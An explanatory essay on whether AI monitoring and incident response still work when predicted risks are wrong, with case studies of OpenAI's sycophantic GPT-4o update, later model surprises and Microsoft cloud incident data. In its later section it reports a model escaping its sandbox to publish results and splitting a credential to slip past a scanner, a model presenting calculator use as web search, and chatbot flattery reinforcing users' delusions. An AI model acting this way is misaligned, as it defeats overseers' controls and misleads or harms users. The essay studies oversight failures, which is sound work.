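# Whether AI monitoring and incident response still work when the predicted risks turn out to be wrong

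## What has been built, and how a prediction can be wrong

Developers and governments monitor AI systems in use by collecting and checking data on them, so that they notice when something has gone wrong. Once someone notices a failure, incident response covers containing it, finding its cause, repairing it and learning from it. Developers began publishing formal plans for severe harms in 2023, and much of what they and governments have built since is based on a short list of expected dangers, such as a chatbot that helps an amateur make a biological weapon.

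Planners have made a misprediction when the failure that occurs differs in kind, cause, place, timing or scale from the one they expected. The outcome then depends on transfer, meaning how well a tool, procedure or institution built for one risk works on another. A smoke detector designed for kitchen fires transfers well to electrical fires but not at all to carbon monoxide.

### From test to post-mortem

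Work starts before release with evaluations, which test whether a model can do something dangerous. The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), a primer by Holden Karnofsky, describes the ideal test for weapons, in which determined people with no relevant training get basic equipment and the model, and their results are compared with those of a control group without the model. Nobody can run that experiment safely, so testers mostly use quick sets of questions about chemistry and biology. They make the questions easier than the real task, so a model that fails them probably could not guide someone through making a weapon either. That inference is reasonable, but a low score on biology questions is not evidence about other risks, such as fraud.

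Test scores matter because of thresholds, which are levels of model ability or harm at which a set measure or a legal duty takes effect. Developers publish their thresholds in safety frameworks, the policies that state which dangerous abilities they test for and what they do when one appears. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, compares the frameworks of twelve companies. Nine define capability thresholds. Eleven name biological or chemical weapons as a danger, and cyberattacks and the automation of AI research are also common entries. Google DeepMind says it sets its thresholds by analysing the "main foreseeable paths" to severe harm.

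*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) describes the monitoring of deployed models as layered. Guard models, which are separate classifiers, read a model's inputs and outputs in real time and flag those they classify as unsafe. Slower classifiers then recheck what the guard models flag. Offline monitors periodically go through pooled logs and can pick up failures that the real-time layer misses. The paper also cites an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. Some harms are spread so thinly that the provider has no signal to detect, and it learns of them only if someone affected complains.

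Every alert needs triage, in which someone sorts false alarms from real incidents, assigns a severity and passes the case to whoever should handle it. The developer can then contain an incident by restricting access, shutting the system down or rolling it back to an earlier version that worked. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, proposes tools to automate such steps. Investigators diagnose the failure using logs saved beforehand, such as records of what users asked, what actions an AI agent took and who approved the latest change. Without those logs, they may never reconstruct the failure. After repairing the system, the developer holds a review, or post-mortem, to change whatever let the failure through.

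On paper, AI incident response follows nearly the same sequence of steps as computer-security incident response. In 2012 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) gave computer-security teams a cycle of preparation, detection and analysis, containment and recovery, and post-incident activity. NIST's *Incident Response* has since moved preparation out of the cycle into general risk management, leaving detect, respond and recover, with continuous improvement throughout. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) maps the response to an AI system that escapes human control onto nearly the same steps as the 2012 cycle.

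### If-then commitments

The list of dangers reflects a way of planning that Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, call predict-then-act. Planners rank risks by likelihood and impact, then prepare for those with the highest expected harm. This is sensible when the rankings are good. When they are not, Mengesha (2026) writes in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, it canion lead to gridlock, because the parties cannot agree on the forecast, or to overconfidence, because they follow a plan and the future turns out differently. The same approach appears in law. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) criticises the EU's AI Act for defining systemic risk by "actual or reasonably foreseeable" negative effects, a definition that leaves little room for a harm that nobody could reasonably foresee until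 it has happened.

If-then commitments partly protect against wrong predictions. As the Carnegie Endowment primer describes them, a developer promises that if a model has capability X, mitigations Y must be in place, and that it will delay release or further development if they are not ready. In Karnofsky's example, X is the ability to advise a malicious actor so well that the actor has a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophic weapon. He calls this a tripwire. Y requires that determined users reliably fail to extract such advice and that terrorists be highly unlikely to obtain the model's weights, the numbers that let anyone who has them run the model. The promise places little burden on the developer if the capability never appears, so people can agree to it whether they expect the capability next year or never. Because tests cannot show exactly where the tripwire lies,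 a developer can leave a buffer and act when a model gets close.

This approach removes the need to forecast when X will happen, but someone still has to predict what X will be and write it down. Mengesha and colleagues therefore consider it only a partial escape from prediction.

Y can also change. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, describe how Anthropic, which published the first such framework in 2023, rewrote it in February 2026. The company dropped its pledge to pause if safeguards were not ready, arguing that pausing alone could let less responsible rivals take the lead. It also removed references to cyber operations and introduced regular Risk Reports, which cover some models that only its staff use. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), at version 3.4 since July, still provides for these reports.

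### How a prediction fails

A harm may be missing from the list of predicted risks. For example, Mengesha finds no explicit trigger or response in the frameworks for significant psychological harm to vulnerable people after sustained use of a chatbot. METR's comparison has no entry under that name either, though Google DeepMind's "harmful manipulation" is close.

A predicted harm can happen in a way that nobody predicted. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović et al., 2025) cites a case from a public database of AI failures in which a warehouse robot ruptured a can of bear spray and injured workers. Anyone who puts robots in a warehouse expects injuries, but probably not this kind.

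A prediction can also be wrong about where the harm happens. A plan that begins at public release doesn't cover a model that does damage inside the company that trained it, which is one reason Williams and Freund welcome reports on internal models.

A prediction can also be wrong only about a risk's timing or scale. A developer that plans its safety hiring around a capability expected in three years is unprepared if it arrives in one. Harms that look trivial individually can be severe in aggregate, a concern Sidhu and colleagues record in the debate over which incidents developers should have to report.

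The distinction matters because these errors affect safeguards in different ways, although real cases mix them. If the prediction misses a harm entirely, the evaluation will miss it too, and quite possibly so will the guard model, since nobody tested for it or trained on it. If the prediction puts the harm in the wrong place, the classifier may be able to recognise it but not be connected where it occurs. If only the date is wrong, the design is sound but the work is unfinished.

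### Documented risks and recorded incidents

Rao and colleagues come closest to counting how often predictions miss, by comparing the risks developers warn about with what has gone wrong. In July 2024 they collected 461,181 model cards, the documents that accompany AI models on the sharing site Hugging Face. Only 64,116 had a section on risk, and about 85% of those had no substantive content, mostly because the developer had left the blank template in place. The remaining 9,668 cards yielded 37,401 mentions of a risk, many of them duplicates. A language model, GPT-4o, extracted the mentions and sorted them into seven categories. Its extraction matched human annotation for 90% of a sample of 50 cards, and its sorting matched for 84% of a sample of 50 risks.

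For comparison the team took 967 risks that researchers had described, from a collection called the MIT Risk Repository, and 869 incidents that the AI Incident Database held in January 2025. These are the shares for five of the seven categories:

| Category | Developers' warnings | Researchers' risks | Recorded incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | 4% | 17% | 22% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 6% | 13% |
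| Privacy and security | 3% | 12% | 8% |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | under 2% | 18% | 4% |
| Overreliance and loss of human agency | 0.6% | 7% | 2% |

Developers concentrated their warnings on the other two categories. Discrimination and toxic content accounted for 44% of their warnings and 27% of incidents, while technical failures and limitations accounted for 37% of their warnings and 24% of incidents. Developers therefore foresaw some of what happened, since about half of all incidents fall in the two categories that received four-fifths of their warnings.

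The largest gap in developers' predictions is malicious use, especially fraud, scams and targeted manipulation, which alone account for 15% of incidents. Rao and colleagues suggest that these harms depend on unpredictable human behaviour, which developers can hardly foresee by examining the model. Researchers predicted malicious use better, but they gave economic and environmental harm far more weight than the incidents support. Rao and colleagues defend that emphasis as forward-looking, because slow harms seldom make the news.

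A prediction can name the right category of risk but misjudge which risks within it are most common. Researchers divided their privacy and security risks evenly between attacks on AI systems and leaks of sensitive information, but leaks made up 7% of incidents and attacks 1%. Some warnings were also too vague to plan from. One developer noted that a text-to-video model "outputs realistic faces", which could refer to deepfake fraud or to many other things.

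These figures support a fairly modest conclusion, that most of the warnings from people who build models concerned risks other than those behind a fifth of the recorded incidents. The figures compare shares of attention with shares of incidents, so a gap shows misplaced emphasis, not necessarily a harm that nobody foresaw. Many lists of risks included fraud, for example. The incidents are also not linked to the particular models on Hugging Face, which are mostly language models, while the database includes warehouse robots and image search. News coverage affects which incidents the database contains. A model card is a much less ambitious document than a safety framework, so the study bears only indirectly on the companies with the most elaborate plans.

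### Measuring transfer

To find out whether monitoring and incident response work even when predictions are wrong, one has to measure them on failures their builders did not plan for. A count of missed predictions does not settle the question.

The natural way to evaluate a monitor is to measure its recall, the share of real failures it flags, on kinds of failure absent from its training data, which engineers call out-of-distribution. The miss rate is one minus recall. A monitor can reach perfect recall by flagging everything, so recall means little without the false positive rate, the share of harmless cases it flags.

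When failures are rare, even an accurate monitor can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose that a million conversations a day include 100 real failures, and that a monitor has a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 1%. It catches 90 failures but also raises 9,999 false alarms, so fewer than one alert in a hundred is real. Now suppose that the 100 failures are of a new kind, on which recall is only 30%. Staff review almost as many alerts to find 30 failures, and the monitor misses the other 70. Sidhu and colleagues list the trade-off between sensitivity and alert fatigue among the field's open problems.

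Time to mitigate is a useful measure of incident response. It runs from the report of an incident until its effects stop, so it can be short even for a failure that went unnoticed for a month.

Measuring response time does not show whether anyone had the duty and the power to act. Mengesha and colleagues raise this question through an imagined case in which an unreleased model copies itself onto rented cloud computers. They ask who would detect it, which agency would be responsible, whom that agency should consult, and what legal powers it would need to stop the model. Laws that require developers to report incidents depend on a recipient who can act on the report.

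Developers' own plans can be noncommittal on this point. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes xAI's framework, under which the company "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" if it determines that keeping the system running would materially raise the chance of a catastrophe. The evaluation reasonably treats the "may" as a weakness, since it allows xAI to shut the system down without requiring it to.

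### Two expectations

Mengesha and colleagues argue that government capabilities designed for one scenario "rarely generalise well". They think even the likeliest scenario will probably not arrive as predicted, so it is unwise to spend narrowly on it. Their main example is Britain, which put an influenza pandemic at the top of its risk register and then faced a coronavirus. Much the same reasoning applies to developers. If a company uses one list of threats to choose its evaluations, set its thresholds and train its guard models, a threat missing from the list is missing from all three, so they are not really separate layers of defence. General practice does not make up for such gaps either, according to *AI Security Priorities*, which describes current responses to AI incidents as fragmented and sometimes improvised.

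The opposite expectation is that a wrong prediction leaves most of the preparation usable, because many harms call for the same countermeasures. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), which sets out Google DeepMind's approach, groups risks by structure, such as whether the adversary is the user or the AI itself. It prefers this to grouping by subject because the structure largely determines which mitigations help. Monitoring and access restrictions help against both a hacker and a would-be poisoner, and the paper also includes monitoring and access control in its defences against a model that works against its own developer. Similarly, a rollback undoes a bad update whatever the fault, provided that the earlier version does not share it.

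The case for pessimism includes some evidence for the optimists' view. When Mengesha and colleagues piloted their planning method, coordination between institutions and between countries came out as useful in most of the scenarios they tried. They had rated only 13 of 65 government capabilities, each at most twice, and they treat the ranking as tentative.

Shah and colleagues base their approach on the assumption that AI abilities will grow without large sudden jumps, so that developers can discover their mistakes by testing as they go. They concede that a single leap from present chatbots to a system that made all human economic activity obsolete would very likely bring some major problem they had failed to foresee.

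Both sides can accept that a bioweapons classifier won't detect fraud and that an off-switch can work in emergencies its designers didn't foresee. They disagree about which part fails first. If most unexpected failures go unnoticed, nobody uses general-purpose containment to stop them. But if somebody usually notices in time and has the authority to act, an incomplete list of threats does much less harm than the pessimists fear.

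## The GPT-4o update that flattered users, April 2025

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. By 29 April it had withdrawn the update because the new version was sycophantic, meaning it sought users' approval at the expense of honesty or their interests. *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, reports that when a user mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it had potential. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) lists replies that were more worrying, including one that praised a user for speaking the truth so clearly after the user described stopping medication and hearing radio signals through the walls.

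OpenAI had many processes for testing models and responding to faults, but had designed almost none of them for flattery. Much of the public evidence comes from OpenAI's post-mortem, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025). It is unusually detailed, but it is a company's account of its own mistake, and employees have given a different account of one point.

### The checks before release

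The post-mortem lists the checks that OpenAI used at the time:

| Check | Aim | Result for the April update |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations, which use fixed sets of prompts | Measure maths, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
| Spot checks by in-house experts | Notice anything that feels wrong in conversation | Some testers felt the behaviour was slightly off |
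| Safety evaluations | Mostly stop malicious users from doing harm; also check answers on suicide and health | No problem reported |
| Frontier-risk tests and red teaming, in which testers attack the model | Find dangerous abilities in cyberattacks or bioweapons, and new risks | No result given; OpenAI reserves these mainly for its most advanced models |
| A/B tests, which give a small group of users the new version and compare | See whether users prefer it | Users liked it |

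OpenAI's safety evaluations could block a launch, but they were mostly designed for cases where the user was the threat, and in this case the user was the person at risk. OpenAI was extending its tests to misbehaviour by the model itself, such as deception, but mostly used those tests to track overall progress. It had no deployment evaluation for sycophancy. Some of its researchers were studying emotional reliance on chatbots, but their work was not yet part of the release process.

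The A/B test had a different weakness because it couldn't distinguish a better model from a more flattering one. Several versions of the update had scored well on intelligence and safety, but one, known internally as HH, stood out with users. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report, citing four employees, that users preferred HH's answers and were more likely to come back to it daily. Flattery can increase both preference and daily use, so the good result was weak evidence that HH didn't flatter users too much.

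OpenAI said that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing, and that some testers were more concerned about a change in tone and style. Three employees told the Times that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy before the release. The two accounts may partly describe the same complaint, since excessive validation is also a matter of tone, but they differ on how clearly the company had been warned. OpenAI decided that positive numbers outweighed the testers' unease, a decision it later called "the wrong call". The software developer Simon Willison considered this the biggest miss. Willison (2025), in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, also compared OpenAI's account of the personality bug to a good post-mortem of a service outage.

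### How users' approval entered the training

OpenAI refines its models partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and training makes the higher-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The signals include correctness, safety and whether users like the response, and their relative weights affect what the model learns. For the April update, OpenAI added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings users give ChatGPT's replies.

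Invented numbers show how an extra signal can change which answer training favours. Suppose the main signal gives a frank answer 0.8 and a flattering answer 0.6, while user feedback gives them 0.5 and 0.9. If the main signal has 90% of the weight and user feedback 10%, the frank answer scores 0.77 and the flattering one 0.63, so training favours frankness. If the main signal's weight falls to 60%, the scores become 0.68 and 0.72, and training favours flattery, even though nobody has changed the main signal or added a reward for flattery as such.

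The update combined several changes, including better use of feedback, memory and fresher data, and each had looked beneficial individually. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. The company also saw cases in which ChatGPT's memory of a user made the flattery worse, but it had no evidence of a broad effect.

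The system prompt, the hidden instructions that precede every conversation, may also have contributed. Goldman (2025), in *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up*, reports that a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have extracted the prompts from before and after the repair. By his account, OpenAI first instructed the model to match the user's "vibe" and later instructed it to avoid "ungrounded or sycophantic flattery". Aidan McLaughlin, a model designer at OpenAI, also said publicly that the update had launched with a system message that had unintended effects. OpenAI has not published an experiment that separates these causes, so their relative importance is uncertain. If the changes caused the flattery in combination, OpenAI was unlikely to find the problem by testing each one separately, as it had done.

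### From rollout to rollback

OpenAI began rolling out the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. It then spent two days watching early usage and internal signals, including user feedback. Users were already complaining on social media, and by Sunday the company had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the worst effects. On Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours because engineers wanted to keep the service stable and avoid introducing new faults. Engadget's *OpenAI rolls back update that made ChatGPT an ass-kissing weirdo* (2025) confirms that all users had an older version by late Tuesday.

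A partial fix took about two days from the first complaints, and the rollback took about four. That is a respectable time to mitigate a fault that OpenAI could not measure. Feedback, prompt changes and rollback all worked because none of them required anyone to have described the fault in advance. Users could complain about anything that annoyed them, and engineers could restore the old model before they understood what was wrong with the new one. They did most of the diagnosis afterwards.

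The rollback fixed less of the problem than this timeline suggests, because the earlier version was also somewhat sycophantic. OpenAI returned to a March version called GG, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, had described "the last couple of" updates as too sycophantic. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the company did not want to lose GG's gains in maths, science and coding by going back further. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety document for a later model, says that the company also adjusted the system prompt of the version that stayed in use, but that prompts have a more limited effect than further training.

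User feedback also failed to reveal the more serious side of the problem. In March 2025, a month before the update, Altman and other leaders received many emails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was explaining the mysteries of the universe to them. The senders were delighted, so a monitoring system that relied on complaints would have classed them as satisfied. OpenAI's investigators were searching conversations for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but not yet for psychological distress or self-harm.

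OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) had also surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and run a month-long study of 981 people. The findings, published in March, showed that the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average, though this does not establish that heavy use caused those outcomes. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the safety researchers' idea for break reminders was set aside for months, partly because some colleagues considered the study too small and not rigorous enough.

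The Times found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. The cases are not confined to the April update, and we can't tell from the count how many crises would have happened anyway. But they suggest that the four-day repair dealt with the most obvious flattery while a slower harm that fewer people complained about continued.

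### Misprediction or neglect?

In its defence, OpenAI wrote, "Our evals won't catch everything", and said it expected to learn about subtle or emerging problems from real use. It also said people had started asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice to an extent it had not seen a year earlier.

This is a weak explanation for the missing sycophancy test. OpenAI had already instructed its models not to be sycophantic in the Model Spec, its public document on how they should behave. Researchers had discussed the risk since at least 2021, and Anthropic had built a test for it in 2022. Steven Adler, who once led OpenAI's testing for dangerous capabilities, wrote in *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?* that OpenAI "hadn't run the right tests" and should have had one for sycophancy.

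OpenAI had also seen people rely on chatbots for emotional support before. In 2020 its researchers examined Replika, an app that used OpenAI's technology to provide artificial companions, and found users who said they depended on these companions to manage depression. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI, told the Times that some of the harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen".

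Georgetown Law's brief describes the release as part of a decline in safety work at OpenAI. It cites an April 2025 Financial Times report that the company had substantially cut the time and resources for safety testing, and notes that OpenAI had just removed "mass manipulation" from its framework for severe risks. This evidence is circumstantial, and longer testing would not have helped much if nobody had used it to measure sycophancy.

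However, Adler also asked what a sycophancy test would have shown. If OpenAI had compared HH only with its already sycophantic predecessor, the increase might have looked tolerable. A test also helps only if a bad result can stop a launch, and OpenAI had just overruled its own testers because of good user numbers.

The missing test therefore seems better described as neglect. But OpenAI did mispredict the cause, since it had not expected a set of apparently helpful changes to combine badly, and the scale, since it had expected a fairly subtle update that needed no announcement. Once the update was out, the engineers had to respond without a detector, regardless of why the test was missing. The incident is good evidence that a rollback can work on a failure that wasn't tested for, but much weaker evidence about harms that nobody has thought of, because users already had a name for flattery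 and recognised it as soon as they saw it.

### The repairs

In the post-mortem, OpenAI promised that concerns about hallucination, deception, reliability or personality could block a launch, even if the evidence was only qualitative and the A/B tests looked good. It also said it would add sycophancy evaluations, sometimes let volunteers try a version early, and announce even subtle updates. If the first promise had been in force in April, the testers' doubts would have carried much more weight. Georgetown Law objected in July that the company had published no technical details of its fixes and had not arranged independent verification of them.

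The first measurements came with GPT-5 in August 2025. OpenAI had scored answers for sycophancy and used the score as a reward signal in training. On a fixed set of conversations, the score (lower is better) fell from 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o to 0.052 for GPT-5's main model. In early tests on real traffic, sycophancy was 69% less common for free users and 75% less common for paying users.

One worry about these results is that training against a score can teach a model to avoid only what the scorer recognises. Adler had told Goldman that a developer might end up teaching a model not to be sycophantic "when it'll be obvious". *GPT-5s Are Alive*, a commentary on the release, accepts that subtler flattery is a large improvement in the short term but argues that it is more dangerous in the long run, because people stop noticing it. If the scorer also misses subtle flattery, a lower score does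 not show whether the model flatters less or only less obviously. The April repair depended on users noticing the flattery, so the concern applies to detection as much as to training.

OpenAI then turned to the harm that the complaints had missed. In OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), dated 27 October, the company estimated how many users showed signs of distress or of unhealthy attachment to the model, and measured how an updated GPT-5 responded to them:

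| Area | Share of weekly users | Fall in undesired responses in real use | Fall according to clinicians, compared with GPT-4o | Automated test: share of good responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 65% | 39% | 27% to 92% |
| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 65% | 52% | 77% to 91% |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment | 0.15% | about 80% | 42% | 50% to 97% |

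ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so 0.07% of users is roughly 560,000 people and 0.15% is 1.2 million. OpenAI warns that such rare conversations are hard to count and that its estimates may change significantly. The real-use and automated figures are relative to the August version of GPT-5, while the clinicians compared the update with GPT-4o on deliberately difficult cases. The clinicians agreed with one another on 71% to 77% of judgements. OpenAI also defined what counted as a good response, so the largest improvements are partly in meeting its own standard.

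Outsiders have broadly confirmed that later models improved. Psychiatrists at Stanford, working with the nonprofit Common Sense Media, found GPT-5 better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems, although it could not pick up harmful patterns over a long conversation. That limitation is significant because many of the reported crises developed in long conversations. Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end*, which draws on a Wall Street Journal report of October 2026, cites two independent studies that found further improvement in GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.6 Sol. By then at least 13 lawsuits had alleged harm from GPT-4o.

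As part of its October 2025 work, OpenAI also added emotional reliance and non-suicidal mental health emergencies to its standard safety tests for future releases, alongside its older tests for suicide and self-harm. It also began searching for conversations about suicide and self-harm.

Users had wanted the April 2025 rollback, but many protested when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 that August, some because they had formed strong bonds with the older model. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* argued that developers should give people several months' notice before withdrawing a model, except where it risks catastrophic harm. OpenAI kept GPT-4o available to paying subscribers until it removed the model from ChatGPT in February 2026. Only 0.1% of customers were still using it, although the Greek news site Liberal.gr, citing TechCrunch, put that at around 800,000 people.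 A developer that tries to contain a model people are attached to may have to act against their wishes, and commercial pressure also works against containment. In October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version was not connecting with users, in a message linked to a memo that set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

### Later surprises

Tests for sycophancy and emotional reliance cover the failures that prompted them. Later events offer a way to judge whether OpenAI got better at catching failures it had not listed, and its own publications describe three surprises.

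The first was trivial in itself. After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and a safety researcher who had noticed several goblins in its metaphors asked colleagues to measure how often it used the word "goblin". Use had risen by 175%. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), the increase did not look alarming, and the company found the cause only after GPT-5.4 produced many more goblins. A reward signal for an optional "Nerdy" personality had favoured answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins in 76.2% of the data sets that OpenAI audited. The habit then spread to conversations without that personality. GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, so the company added an instruction to Codex, its coding tool, to suppress mentions of the creatures.

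The goblin problem was not serious enough to block a launch, but it was uncomfortably similar to the April 2025 incident. In both cases, a reward signal had unintended effects, people noticed them before any evaluation detected them, and the quick fix was a prompt change. Diagnosis took months in the goblin case, perhaps because the stakes were so low.

GPT-5.1 had another unexpected habit, which OpenAI calls calculator hacking: it used a browser tool as a calculator while presenting the action as a web search. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a method that would have surfaced this before release. Engineers take recent conversations with identifying details removed and replace the old model's last reply with one from the new model. They then search the new replies for new kinds of misbehaviour and estimate how common each known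 kind will be. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* reports a test on GPT-5.4 with predictions registered in advance. Among behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the method correctly forecast whether they would become more or less common 92% of the time.

This method addresses the April 2025 problem better than another test for a specific fault would, because nobody has to choose prompts with a particular failure in mind. But the calculator result is retrospective, and a person or system still has to recognise bad replies. The method also cannot be expected to measure behaviours that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. Because it simulates one reply at a time, it may be poorly suited to harms that build up as a user and a new model influence each other over weeks.

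The third surprise was more serious, and OpenAI found it before any public release. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that could work alone for very long periods, which the company had given to a limited number of staff under monitoring. The model was told to post some results only to Slack, but it spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, the restricted environment meant to block outside access, and published the results on GitHub. In another task, a scanner blocked the model from using an access credential. The model split the credential into two disguised pieces and reassembled it later, writing openly that it was doing this to get past the scanner.

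The existing evaluations had caught neither behaviour. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the incidents, trained the model to remember its instructions better over long tasks, and added a monitor that follows the whole task and can stop it. When engineers replayed a small set of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged those they missed to be low in severity. It then restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention in the following weeks. That is a short record, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) similarly cautions that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

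None of these accounts describes a release that the new behaviour checks blocked. The checks may have done more good than the public record shows, because outsiders would not see the problems in a model that never shipped. The clearest improvement is that OpenAI discovered the long-running model's behaviour in 2026 while only a limited group of employees was using it, with a monitor in place and the power to pause. It had discovered its April 2025 mistake after giving the update to all of ChatGPT's users, about 500 million people a week.

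## Microsoft's cloud monitors when generative AI arrived

OpenAI's sycophantic update was one incident, so it is weak evidence about how often monitors miss failures their designers did not expect. Microsoft has a much larger record. It already ran a very large cloud business when it began selling generative AI through services such as Azure OpenAI, which lets customers use OpenAI's models on Microsoft's computers. For many of the new services, engineers adapted monitoring frameworks they had built for conventional ones. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) compared incidents in the generative AI services with incidents in the conventional ones. The 38.3% figure that Sidhu and colleagues cite for incidents reported by people comes from this study.

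The comparison is close to a natural experiment because both kinds of service were run by the same company and tracked in the same incident database. But the generative AI services were also newer, so the comparison can't fully separate the effect of the kind of service from the effect of its age.

### The incident records

Microsoft's engineers log each incident in a shared database, with its severity, cause, discussion and fix. Chen and colleagues studied incidents from June 2020 to February 2024 that engineers had already dealt with. They classed an incident as related to generative AI if it belonged to a service such as Azure OpenAI or if its title contained a term such as "GPT" or "LLM" (large language model). This gave them hundreds of thousands of incidents, which they compared with an equal number from other services.

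To study causes and fixes, they read a smaller set of severe incidents that had a detailed explanation, leaving out false alarms. Two researchers independently sorted 40% of these into categories, checked the categories on another 20%, and then labelled the rest. Their agreement, corrected for chance, was between 0.89 and 0.93, where 1 is perfect. They reported the best of several rounds, so these scores are probably a little high.

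Microsoft's policy kept the real counts secret, and the paper reports time to mitigate in normalised units, so readers can compare averages but cannot convert them into hours.

### What the monitors missed

| Measure | Generative AI | Other services |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents reported by people | 38.3% | 13.7% |
| False alarms among monitors' reports | 11.0% | 3.8% |
| False alarms among people's reports | 6.6% | 4.8% |
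| Distinct monitors per 100 monitor-reported incidents | 25.9 | 74.4 |
| Average time to mitigate, in normalised units | 1.12 | 0.65 |

Excluding false alarms, monitors reported about 60% of the generative AI incidents on record and 86% of the others. They missed nearly three times as large a share of the generative AI incidents, roughly 40% compared with 14%. The true miss rates must be higher for both groups, because the database doesn't include failures that nobody noticed.

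Chen and colleagues attribute the false alarms mainly to over-sensitive monitors. But more sensitive monitors should also miss fewer incidents, and here both misses and false alarms increased. This suggests some monitors were measuring the wrong things, or that engineers had not yet set up the right ones.

The count of distinct monitors is harder to interpret. Monitors that raised alerts did so about four times each on average in generative AI and 1.3 times elsewhere, which Chen and colleagues take as a sign that generative AI has too little variety in its monitors. However, the comparison incidents came from all over Microsoft's cloud, where different services have their own monitors. A sample spread over more services would contain more distinct monitors even if each service were no better covered.

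### Outages and bad answers

One monitor in the study raises an alert when more than 4% of a service's calls to other services fail within an hour. It can detect a broken machine, a software bug or an expired password equally well, because all of them make calls fail. When a generative model returns a fluent but wrong answer, however, the call still succeeds, so the monitor does not count it as a failure.

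Chen and colleagues call this invalid inference, and it made up 14.5% of the severe incidents. Most of these incidents involved poor answers, and the rest involved content filters that let harmful text through or blocked harmless text. Engineers can ask the model to judge its own answer, train a second model on human-labelled examples, or ask the same question several times and check whether the answers agree. Chen and colleagues considered none of these methods cheap or effective enough.

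Microsoft's *Intelligent monitoring*, which summarises a study of a year of cloud incidents, lists missing monitors and missing signals as separate reasons why incidents go undetected. Engineers can add a missing monitor once they know about the gap, but to detect a bad answer from a generative AI model, they may first have to devise a signal for the monitor to track.

Anthropic had the same difficulty in 2025. Its report *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three infrastructure bugs that made its Claude models give worse answers. The first bug appeared on 5 August and sent 0.8% of requests for one model to the wrong servers. A routine change on 29 August greatly increased that share, which reached 16% in the worst hour on 31 August. Another bug occasionally inserted Thai or Chinese characters into English answers.

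Anthropic's evaluations did not detect the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Users began complaining in early August, but their complaints looked like normal variation in feedback, and the company did not open an investigation until late in the month. Its privacy controls then limited which conversations engineers could read.

Much the same happened in spring 2026 with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, neither staff use nor evaluations initially reproduced the problems users were reporting. One cause was a bug that repeatedly deleted the model's earlier reasoning, which made it seem forgetful. Human review, automated review and several kinds of test had all missed the bug. When engineers later repeated the automated review with a newer model, Opus 4.7, and gave it all the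 relevant code, it found the bug. Such a review might catch some faults before release, without anyone having to recognise a bad answer afterwards.

### New failures or new services?

Bad answers can't explain the whole gap between Microsoft's generative AI and conventional services. Even if people, not monitors, had reported every case of invalid inference, they would still have reported about 28% of the remaining generative AI incidents, twice the share for conventional services. This estimate is rough because the 14.5% figure comes only from severe incidents. But it implies that the monitors also missed many slowdowns and failed deployments, which are familiar problems in any cloud service.

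The most likely reason is that many of the services were unfinished, with 45.9% still in development or preview. *Intelligent Monitoring Framework for Cloud Services* (2024), which examined monitors from 791 Microsoft services, notes that engineers change and add monitors in response to incidents. Engineers working on a new service have had few incidents to learn from, whatever technology it uses.

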